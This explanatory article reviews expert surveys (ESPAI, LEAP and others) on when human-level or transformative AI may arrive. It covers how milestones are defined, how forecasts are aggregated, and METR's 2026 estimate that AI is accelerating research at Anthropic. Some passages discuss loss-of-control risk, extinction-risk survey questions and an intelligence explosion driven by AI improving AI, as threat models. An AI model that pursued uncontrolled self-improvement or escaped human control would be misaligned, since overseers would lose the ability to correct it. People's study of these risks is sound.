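# Expert opinion on how near transformative AI is, and what the lack of a theory of deep learning means for it

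## What the question means and which surveys have asked it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or driving a car. Since the 2010s its dominant method has been deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Researchers disagree about how much this method will achieve and how soon. Since the early 1970s they have been asked when machines will match or surpass human beings, at first in short questionnaires and more recently in large surveys, interviews and standing panels. They also lack an agreed theory of why deep learning works as well as it does, which complicates any forecast of what it will do next.

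### The precipice claim

Some people inside and outside the field think AI is close to a change that is large, fast and hard to reverse (the "precipice claim"). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recently warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His warning is close to the precipice claim but weaker, because he describes a risk and doesn't predict that the loss of control will happen.

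People who make the precipice claim usually mean that the change is near, that it would be sudden and hard to reverse, and that the people bringing it about do not understand it well. Each of these can be true while the others are false. Machines might become able to do all human work within ten years, and hospitals, courts and building firms might then take another forty to adopt them. Or little might change until 2150, and then everything might change within five years. A technology can also be poorly understood without causing sudden, irreversible change. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. And a change can be hard to reverse without being sudden, as with electricity, which spread over decades but which no modern city could now give up.

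Surveys mostly ask about nearness, suddenness and irreversible outcomes separately. They measure nearness by asking when some milestone will be reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) addresses suddenness by asking researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the survey's version of the argument, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. The same survey series covers irreversible outcomes by asking about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by the human species.

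### How training works, and why it leaves so much unexplained

A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers go in, standing for words or for the brightness of pixels. Each layer of the network multiplies them by adjustable numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the output to the next layer. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Nobody chooses them by hand. For a language model, the usual procedure runs like this:

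1. Engineers fill the parameters with random numbers, so that the output is at first noise.
2. The training program feeds in the opening of a passage and holds back the next word.
3. The network produces a probability for every word that might come next.
4. A formula, the loss, scores the result. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3, a probability of 50% gives about 0.7, and certainty gives 0.
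5. Calculus shows, for every parameter at once, in which direction a slight change would lower the loss.
6. The program moves each parameter a tiny step in that direction (new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss) and goes back to step 2 with more text.

The loop runs over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the network further, rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as code that runs correctly.

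Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters while keeping the basic method much the same. As these three grow together, the average loss falls along a curve smooth enough for developers to plan a large training run from several small ones. But the loss is an average over a great deal of text, so developers can't tell from it which abilities will come with the next improvement, and people who ask when human-level AI will arrive want to know about abilities.

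Engineers can build a neural network without being able to explain why it works. They know its layout, the data, the loss and the rule for changing the parameters, and they can print out every parameter, but they can't explain what all those numbers do together. If a payroll program gets the tax wrong, a programmer can look for the line that calculates tax, because somebody wrote it for that purpose. A language model that handles French grammar has no such line. Training adjusted billions of numbers to lower the loss, and the model learned French grammar as a result. A cattle breeder is in a similar position. By choosing the best milkers in each generation, the breeder can produce a herd that gives far more milk, and can describe exactly how this happened without knowing which genes changed or what they do in the cow.

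Two kinds of research try to fill the gap. Interpretability explains what happens inside a particular trained model. A theory of deep learning would be a more general set of principles that explains and predicts how training works and what it produces. Researchers have partial results in both, but experts are still often surprised. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the field's recent lesson has been that some approaches work much better than one might have expected. Aircraft engineers, who have a good theory of lift, are seldom surprised by how well a wing performs.

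### The milestones

The question of when AI will "match people" is too vague to answer until someone specifies at which tasks, compared with which people, and at what price. Survey designers have specified these differently, so they have asked about different milestones, which could happen decades apart.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition concerns only effects, so a machine of any design could meet it. The closest survey question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. LEAP asks what level AI will have reached by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by impact. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes credit cards as a technology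 of the decade (Level 7), electricity as one of the century (Level 8), and agriculture as one of the millennium (Level 9), and it places the rise of humans at Level 10. Transformative AI would fall around Levels 8 and 9.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times, uses two milestones for machine ability. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They define full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Only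 the HLMI question includes the assumption that scientific activity continues without major disruption.

LEAP's spring 2026 survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by two criteria, and a commercially available AI system has to meet both:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that the professional performs.
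- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks, and lets the machine cost more than the worker, whereas HLMI requires it to be cheaper. But it is also harder because it requires a single system that is already on sale, while a different machine for every task would satisfy HLMI. Panelists estimate the chance that more than half of LEAP's own members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, so each answer is partly a forecast of other people's judgment. A footnote on the same page describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. The two criteria are the better definition to use when quoting the forecast.

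Older surveys used the same words for other things. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but required only that it "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower standard than beating every worker an employer might hire at every task. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey from late 2019, asked about something in between, machines that can do every or almost every task that humans can do now. A forecast date for one of these definitions therefore doesn't apply to the others, even when the label is the same.

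### Two hard cases

A system that surpassed every living mathematician but could not wire a house would not be HLMI, because a single missing task rules that out. ESPAI lists both abilities among its separate tasks, as wiring a house and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar reward. FAOL would not have arrived either, because electricians would still do something that no machine could. If the system could do only mathematics, it would also fall short of LEAP's AGI, which covers every non-physical occupation.

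Now suppose that the system is just as good at law, accounting, programming and all other desk work, but still cannot wire a house. It does not qualify as HLMI or FAOL. It meets LEAP's definition if it is on sale at an acceptable price. Whether it meets Müller and Bostrom's definition depends on how one counts, because it might cover most professions on a list but not the work that most people do. Müller and Bostrom concede that they should perhaps have specified which they meant. Whether it meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "almost". It counts as transformative AI if it speeds up science and business enough, even though it cannot wire a house and demand for electricians may rise.

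The other case is a job that machines could do but aren't allowed to. Suppose a machine could dispense medicines more accurately and cheaply than any pharmacist, but the law reserved the work for people. The occupation would still be fully automatable under ESPAI's definition, which requires only that automation be feasible. If every occupation were in this position, FAOL would be achieved without a single worker being replaced. The name "full automation of labor" is therefore misleading, and a forecast of FAOL is not a forecast of unemployment. Laws can affect whether LEAP's AGI is reached only because LEAP requires the system to be commercially available, so a ban on selling it at all would matter but a ban on using it in pharmacies would not. Transformative AI is the milestone that a ban on use can hold back, because a machine that nobody uses has little effect on the economy.

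Survey respondents give very different dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), even though the two seem very similar. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left over. This puzzling gap belongs among the effects of question wording.

### Probabilities, medians and cumulative curves

A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2045 thinks it as likely as not to have arrived by then, which is different from expecting it in 2045. One year with one probability conveys little, so surveys ask for several. Suppose a respondent gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. That implies a 40% chance that the milestone falls between 2030 and 2045, a 40% chance that it falls between 2045 and 2090, and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

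A line through such points is a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone will have been reached by any given year. The curve cannot fall, because a milestone reached by 2045 has also been reached by 2046. The respondent's median year is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

ESPAI asks half of its respondents how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks the other half for the chance within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In principle, both formats give points on the same curve.

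A survey then has to combine many people's answers into one. The simplest method is to take the median, the middle answer when all are sorted by size. If five people name 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500 as their 50% year, the median is 2040, while the mean, or ordinary average, is 2133. The one extreme answer raises the mean by almost a century. This happens constantly with dates, because respondents can name years far in the future but none in the past. Müller and Bostrom, who offered respondents years from 2012 to 5000, report both the median and the mean and point out that the median is always earlier.

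ESPAI averages whole curves instead. Grace and colleagues first fit a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a long tail toward late dates, to each respondent's three points. Then, for every year *t*, they average the probabilities:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

where *F*₁ is the first respondent's curve, *F*₂ the second's, and so on for all *n* respondents. If one person gives a milestone an 80% chance by 2040 and another gives it 20%, the aggregate forecast for 2040 is 50%, a figure that neither of them holds. A headline such as "researchers give a 50% chance by year X" therefore describes the averaged curve. It need not match what the middle respondent thinks.

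None of these methods handles the answer "never" well. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose it but left those answers out of their averages. ESPAI fits gamma curves, which all eventually approach 100%, so they can represent very late dates but not "never". LEAP first asks for the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, then for the year it will arrive if it does. Read alone, the second answer makes AGI by a given date seem more likely than the respondent thinks it is. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance this century, and a median year of 2050 if it comes, gives it only a 30% chance by 2050.

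### The main surveys

Early polls were small, and several were taken among conference attendees. Müller and Bostrom list a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, an electronic vote at a 2006 Dartmouth meeting, and paper questionnaires at two conferences, with 21 replies in 2009 and 35 in 2011. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they surveyed four groups themselves: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited authors in the field.

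ESPAI is larger and selects people by publication record. The 2016 and 2022 rounds went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 the organizers added three more conferences and a journal and wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, around 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the reply counts for all four rounds. It wrongly calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, since the 2023 round had 2,778 replies.

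The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, polled researchers for a report on the future of the field, published in March 2025. LEAP began a few months later. Its panel includes computer scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. At the start, it also included around 1,400 especially engaged members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

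| Survey | Date | People asked | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to May 2013 | Four groups of experts, 549 people | 170 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Recent authors at six publication venues, around 20,000 people | 2,778 |
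| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 |
| AAAI 2025 | Published March 2025 | AI researchers, mostly academics | 475 |
| LEAP | Repeated since summer 2025 | A standing panel of experts and superforecasters, plus members of the public | 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave and the eighth (April to May 2026) |

Other researchers have gathered opinion through interviews and Delphi studies, which do not fit such a table. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The sample is too small to represent the field, but interviewers can ask people to explain their views. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *Artificial General Intelligence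 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, several of them about single sectors such as health care or manufacturing.

ESPAI and LEAP are the two series that can show opinion changing over time. ESPAI puts almost the same questions to a new sample in each round, so a shift between rounds may mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers replied. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so a shift among those who stay on the panel can't be due to different people replying. However, its record covers less than two years, compared with eight for ESPAI.

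## How soon researchers expect human-level AI

Researchers asked about tasks expect human-level AI around the middle of this century, while those asked about occupations expect it in the next century. Nearly all of these answers predate the advances of autumn 2026. A few forecasters have revised their dates since then, and some of them now expect machines to take over AI research in 2027.

The table gives the year by which each group thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The ESPAI years come from averaging respondents' probability curves, and the other years are the median responses.

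| Survey | When people answered | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012 to 2013 | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | around 2040 to 2050 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | FAOL | 2136 |
| ESPAI | Summer 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| ESPAI | Summer 2022 | FAOL | 2164 |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |
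| LEAP, experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, assuming it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, assuming it comes before 2100 | 2047 |

### High-level machine intelligence

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an earlier date than the researchers who answered ESPAI three years later. But the ESPAI milestone is much harder to reach, so the difference doesn't show that opinion became more pessimistic in between.

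The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved by 13 years in about fifteen months. The year by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance was 37 years away in the summer of 2022 and 24 years away in October 2023. Grace and colleagues tested whether the drop could be due to chance differences in who replied, comparing the two rounds among people who had named a year for a given probability. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in ten thousand times (*p* = .0001). The 2023 round also surveyed authors at four additional venues, but their opinions resembled those of authors at the original two, so the added venues don't explain the drop either.

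It is harder to say why the date moved. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, and prominent researchers signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. Either the release or the letters could have changed people's minds. But the 2023 round drew nearly four times as many replies, so most of its respondents had no earlier answer to change.

The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, a much smaller shift than in the year with a 50% chance. In 2023, researchers as a group gave a 10% chance that by 2027 machines would do everything, including surgery and house wiring, better and more cheaply than people.

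Forecasts for narrower tasks moved even less. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 of them, such as folding laundry, writing a song that passes for a new one by Taylor Swift, and building a payment website from scratch. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, researchers gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. One reason these forecasts moved less than the HLMI forecast is that they had less room to move. In 2023 researchers gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years, and a task expected in seven years can't move 13 years closer. But compared with 2016, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 original tasks and earlier dates for three, while they brought HLMI, which covers every task, forward by 14 years. This suggests they are probably not deriving one forecast from the other.

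### Full automation of labor

The FAOL date went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. In all three rounds it was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date, a gap that Grace and colleagues cannot explain and that may be a framing effect. Both milestones come from the same survey, so a newspaper can report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people in 2047 or in 2116, and cite the same paper either way. (ESPAI put the HLMI question to 1,714 people in 2023 and the FAOL question to 774.)

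The swings of 28 and 48 years reflect fairly modest changes of opinion, because the FAOL curve is so flat. In the 2023 forecast, the chance of FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, a rise of about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a shift of ten percentage points in average opinion would move the 50% year by roughly twenty years. The HLMI curve climbs from 10% to 50% between 2027 and 2047, or two points a year, so the same shift would move its 50% year by about five years. The drop in the FAOL date from 2164 to 2116 is statistically significant (*p* = .0052), but the exact year deserves little weight.

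Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher could be automated. They also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. The dates for all four listed occupations were earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. Compared with 2016, however, the 2023 dates were later for truck driver, surgeon and salesperson, and earlier only for AI researcher. AI research is the job respondents know best, and automating it could speed up the automation of all the others.

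### An estimate from past progress

Grace and colleagues also approached the date indirectly. They asked each respondent which area of AI they had worked in longest, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered since they started. If progress continues at the same speed, the remaining wait follows:

*remaining years = years worked × (1 − f) / f*

where *f* is the fraction of the distance covered. Suppose somebody has worked on speech recognition for 12 years and thinks the field has come 40% of the way in that time. Then 60% remains, and at the same speed it will take 12 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 18 years. The median projection in the survey was 19 years, which from 2023 means about 2042. That is fairly close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI and very far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

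An advantage of this method is that people report on something they have watched. But the result depends heavily on a fraction that nobody can measure. If the speech researcher had said 30% instead of 40%, the estimated wait would have been 28 years.

Two other problems affect the date in opposite ways. The formula ignores acceleration, yet 60% of the 2023 respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Allowing for that would bring the date closer. But each projection covers only one area, while HLMI requires all of them, including the slowest. If half of all areas need more than 19 years, HLMI must take longer than that too. It isn't obvious which correction is larger, so 2042 is best read as a rough check that the HLMI answers are not wildly out of line with what researchers see in their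 own work, rather than as a refinement of 2047.

### The 2024 round

ESPAI went out again in December 2024, and 1,580 researchers who had published at top AI venues replied. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 under the heading "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so forecasts had generally moved earlier again since 2023.

One result shows how out of date these opinions already were when they appeared. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026, the same month the survey came out.

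The 2054 date also seems inconsistent with the HLMI forecast. A year earlier, researchers had expected machines that can do every task better than people by 2047, and those tasks should include mathematics. The simplest explanation is that respondents answer each question on its own, as the forecasts for tasks and occupations also suggest. But the two dates could both be right, because a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still fail on a problem that has gone unsolved for a century.

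### LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster put it at 2047. AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

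Taking this doubt into account moves the dates back. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives:

| Year | Chance of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Chance of AGI overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Linear interpolation between the last two rows puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions, and it may not match any one panelist's view. Still, the claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel said.

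These dates are no earlier than ESPAI's, which is a little surprising. AGI as LEAP defines it doesn't have to wire a house or perform surgery, and LEAP's panelists had seen two and a half more years of progress than the researchers who gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. However, LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and its definition requires a product on sale and agreement among the panelists, both of which could lag behind the technology.

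LEAP's forecasts can be compared with those from its first wave, in the summer of 2025, on AI's impact but not on the date of AGI. In the eighth wave, panelists again estimated how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but barely moved for the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the likeliest level rose from 38% to 53%. The level superforecasters most often chose as likeliest rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Individually, 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

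The experts thought a large impact from AI was much more likely than AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would be at Level 8 by 2040, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. That is a 70% chance in total of an impact at least as large as electricity's, compared with roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The typical expert therefore seems to think that AI can transform the economy without matching strong professionals at every desk job, so AGI forecasts may be the wrong guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

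According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in the first wave also gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer, develops new cures for cancer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. This figure is often quoted, but a reader who checked the full report argued that the summary misstates the experts' answers. Until this is settled, the 23% is weak evidence about timing.

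Panelists in the eighth wave also forecast when AI would reach a nearer milestone, on a benchmark run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The benchmark measures how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before a model's success rate drops below a set level. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the wave opened, the best model managed 1.5 hours. Three days before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed about double that, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

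### How far researchers disagree

The 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is an average, so it doesn't show how much respondents agreed. Every respondent could have said 10%, or one in ten could have been certain while the rest ruled it out.

Individual researchers' forecasts vary widely. Grace and colleagues plotted a random sample of the individual curves behind the average, and in both 2022 and 2023 some climb steeply within a few years while others stay low for decades. The error band around the average is narrower in 2023 only because more people replied. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, but it doesn't mean that respondents agree more. Some of the disagreement is related to background, as researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those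 with one from North America in all three rounds through 2023.

LEAP's range from 2039 to 2065 measures how unsure the typical expert is. It would be just as wide if all the experts gave identical answers, so it doesn't show how many of them expect AGI in the 2030s.

People who forecast AI progress as a hobby or profession tend to give earlier dates than survey respondents. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in an open exercise on predicting AI in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for machines better than humans at every cognitive task. That is a lower bar than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, but it is not obviously lower than LEAP's AGI, which the median expert expected twenty years later. Even forecasters who follow the field closely disagree. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland,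 whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away.

### Revisions in autumn 2026

All the surveys in this section predate the advances of autumn 2026. The latest ESPAI answers are from December 2024. LEAP's eighth wave is more recent, but it closed four months before OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem and six months before METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

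That estimate led the AI Futures Project to change its dates. The forecasting organization, whose members include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" likely to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could keep only one of the two. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

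Their reasoning starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extended the trend in several ways:

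- A straight-line extension of "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to try next, reaches the milestone in July or September 2027.
- An exponential fitted to people's own reports of how much AI raises their output reaches it in mid-2028.
- Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI has automated, carried forward, point to late 2027.
- The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and a later date when they also require the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May.

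These dates agree well, but much of the evidence behind them concerns one company, so they are weaker evidence than independent forecasts would be. If METR's estimate is too high, several of these dates should be later. The group says it published in a hurry and may have made modeling errors, though it thinks these are unlikely to undermine the main conclusion. The dates could also be too late, because most of the simple extensions leave out the further acceleration that automated research would bring.

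The AI Futures Project's white-collar forecast is strikingly high compared with the surveys. The project gives at least a 35% chance by the end of 2027, while LEAP's figures from the spring imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two forecasts cover about the same range of work, but the AI Futures Project sets a higher standard, requiring machines better than top experts and not just better than the 90th percentile. Its forecast for AI research alone is harder to compare, because a machine could replace AI researchers and still be unable to do most other jobs.

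Other statements from the same weeks sound similar but claim less. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a Defense One article published on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The article points to AI speeding up research. This is the earliest date worth considering, not the most likely one. ESPAI's respondents had already given HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and although superintelligence goes further than HLMI, the two views are largely compatible. A 35–65% chance of automating all white-collar work by the end of 2027 is much harder to reconcile with the 2023 average.

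Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he wrote that the article had underestimated the pace of progress, though this doesn't by itself imply a new date.

Two executives have gone further and said that AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." Both run companies that profit from this belief. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so their statements can't be checked as they stand. Benchmarks don't settle whether they are right. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9%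 with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning. Neither score shows whether Astra meets LEAP's definition, which covers every desk occupation.

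## Whether researchers expect the change to be sudden or dangerous

Researchers who answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) mostly doubted that technology would speed up dramatically as soon as machines could outdo people at everything. But they thought it was possible, and typically put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or 10%. They answered well before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

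### The intelligence-explosion questions

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. In ESPAI's version of this argument, AI systems that do nearly all research could set off a feedback loop that makes technology advance more than ten times faster in under five years. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that this argument is more or less right. In 2022 and again in 2023, the middle respondent chose the "even chance" option, which covered probabilities from 41% to 60%.

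Two further questions asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived. The median answers in 2023 were:

| Outcome | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Researchers can consistently call the argument as likely as not to be right and give only a 20% chance to a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI. The argument covers a period of up to five years, which begins once AI systems are doing nearly all research. HLMI requires only that people could build such systems. Companies would still have to build them and hand the research over, which could take years. The argument also claims only that the loop "could" cause the speed-up.

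These numbers can be consistent with each other. For example, a hypothetical researcher might give the argument a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, she expects the speed-up within two years of HLMI with 40% probability, and within thirty years with certainty. If it is wrong, she gives a 60% chance that technology speeds up dramatically within thirty years by some slower route. Overall, she puts the chance of a speed-up at 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% within two years and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% within thirty.

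Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility, which seems right. Researchers gave the same medians in 2016, except that they put the chance of vastly superhuman AI within thirty years at 50% instead of 60%. Their views on how sudden the aftermath of HLMI would be have hardly changed since then, even though they have revised their estimates of when HLMI will arrive.

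The two follow-up questions cover only the period after HLMI, but AI could speed up AI research long before machines can do every physical task. A researcher who expected most of the acceleration to come before HLMI had no good way to say so.

### How METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

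The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After also considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

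METR calculated ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that the 1.4 figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see a single jump, at the release of Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. That interpretation is hard to defend when unreleased models are included.

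Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR is much less sure how much of the acceleration to credit to AI, and outsiders can't check its guess of about 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster.

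METR's estimate supports the first step of the intelligence-explosion argument, that AI can speed up AI research, but falls well short of establishing the conclusion. The ESPAI question was about a tenfold acceleration of technology in general, whereas METR found a twofold acceleration in one company's progress on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for and to score. Faster AI research also does not directly shorten drug trials or the construction of power stations.

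Still, the result surprised people who study the question closely. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

A one-time doubling of the pace of progress would be important but would not be an explosion. If the pace doubled every year, it would pass ten times its original level in the fourth year (2, 4, 8, 16). An explosion therefore depends on whether faster progress leads to further acceleration.

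Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it might, and quickly. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She starts by asking how much AI must already be helping researchers:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rates of the two therefore add up. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
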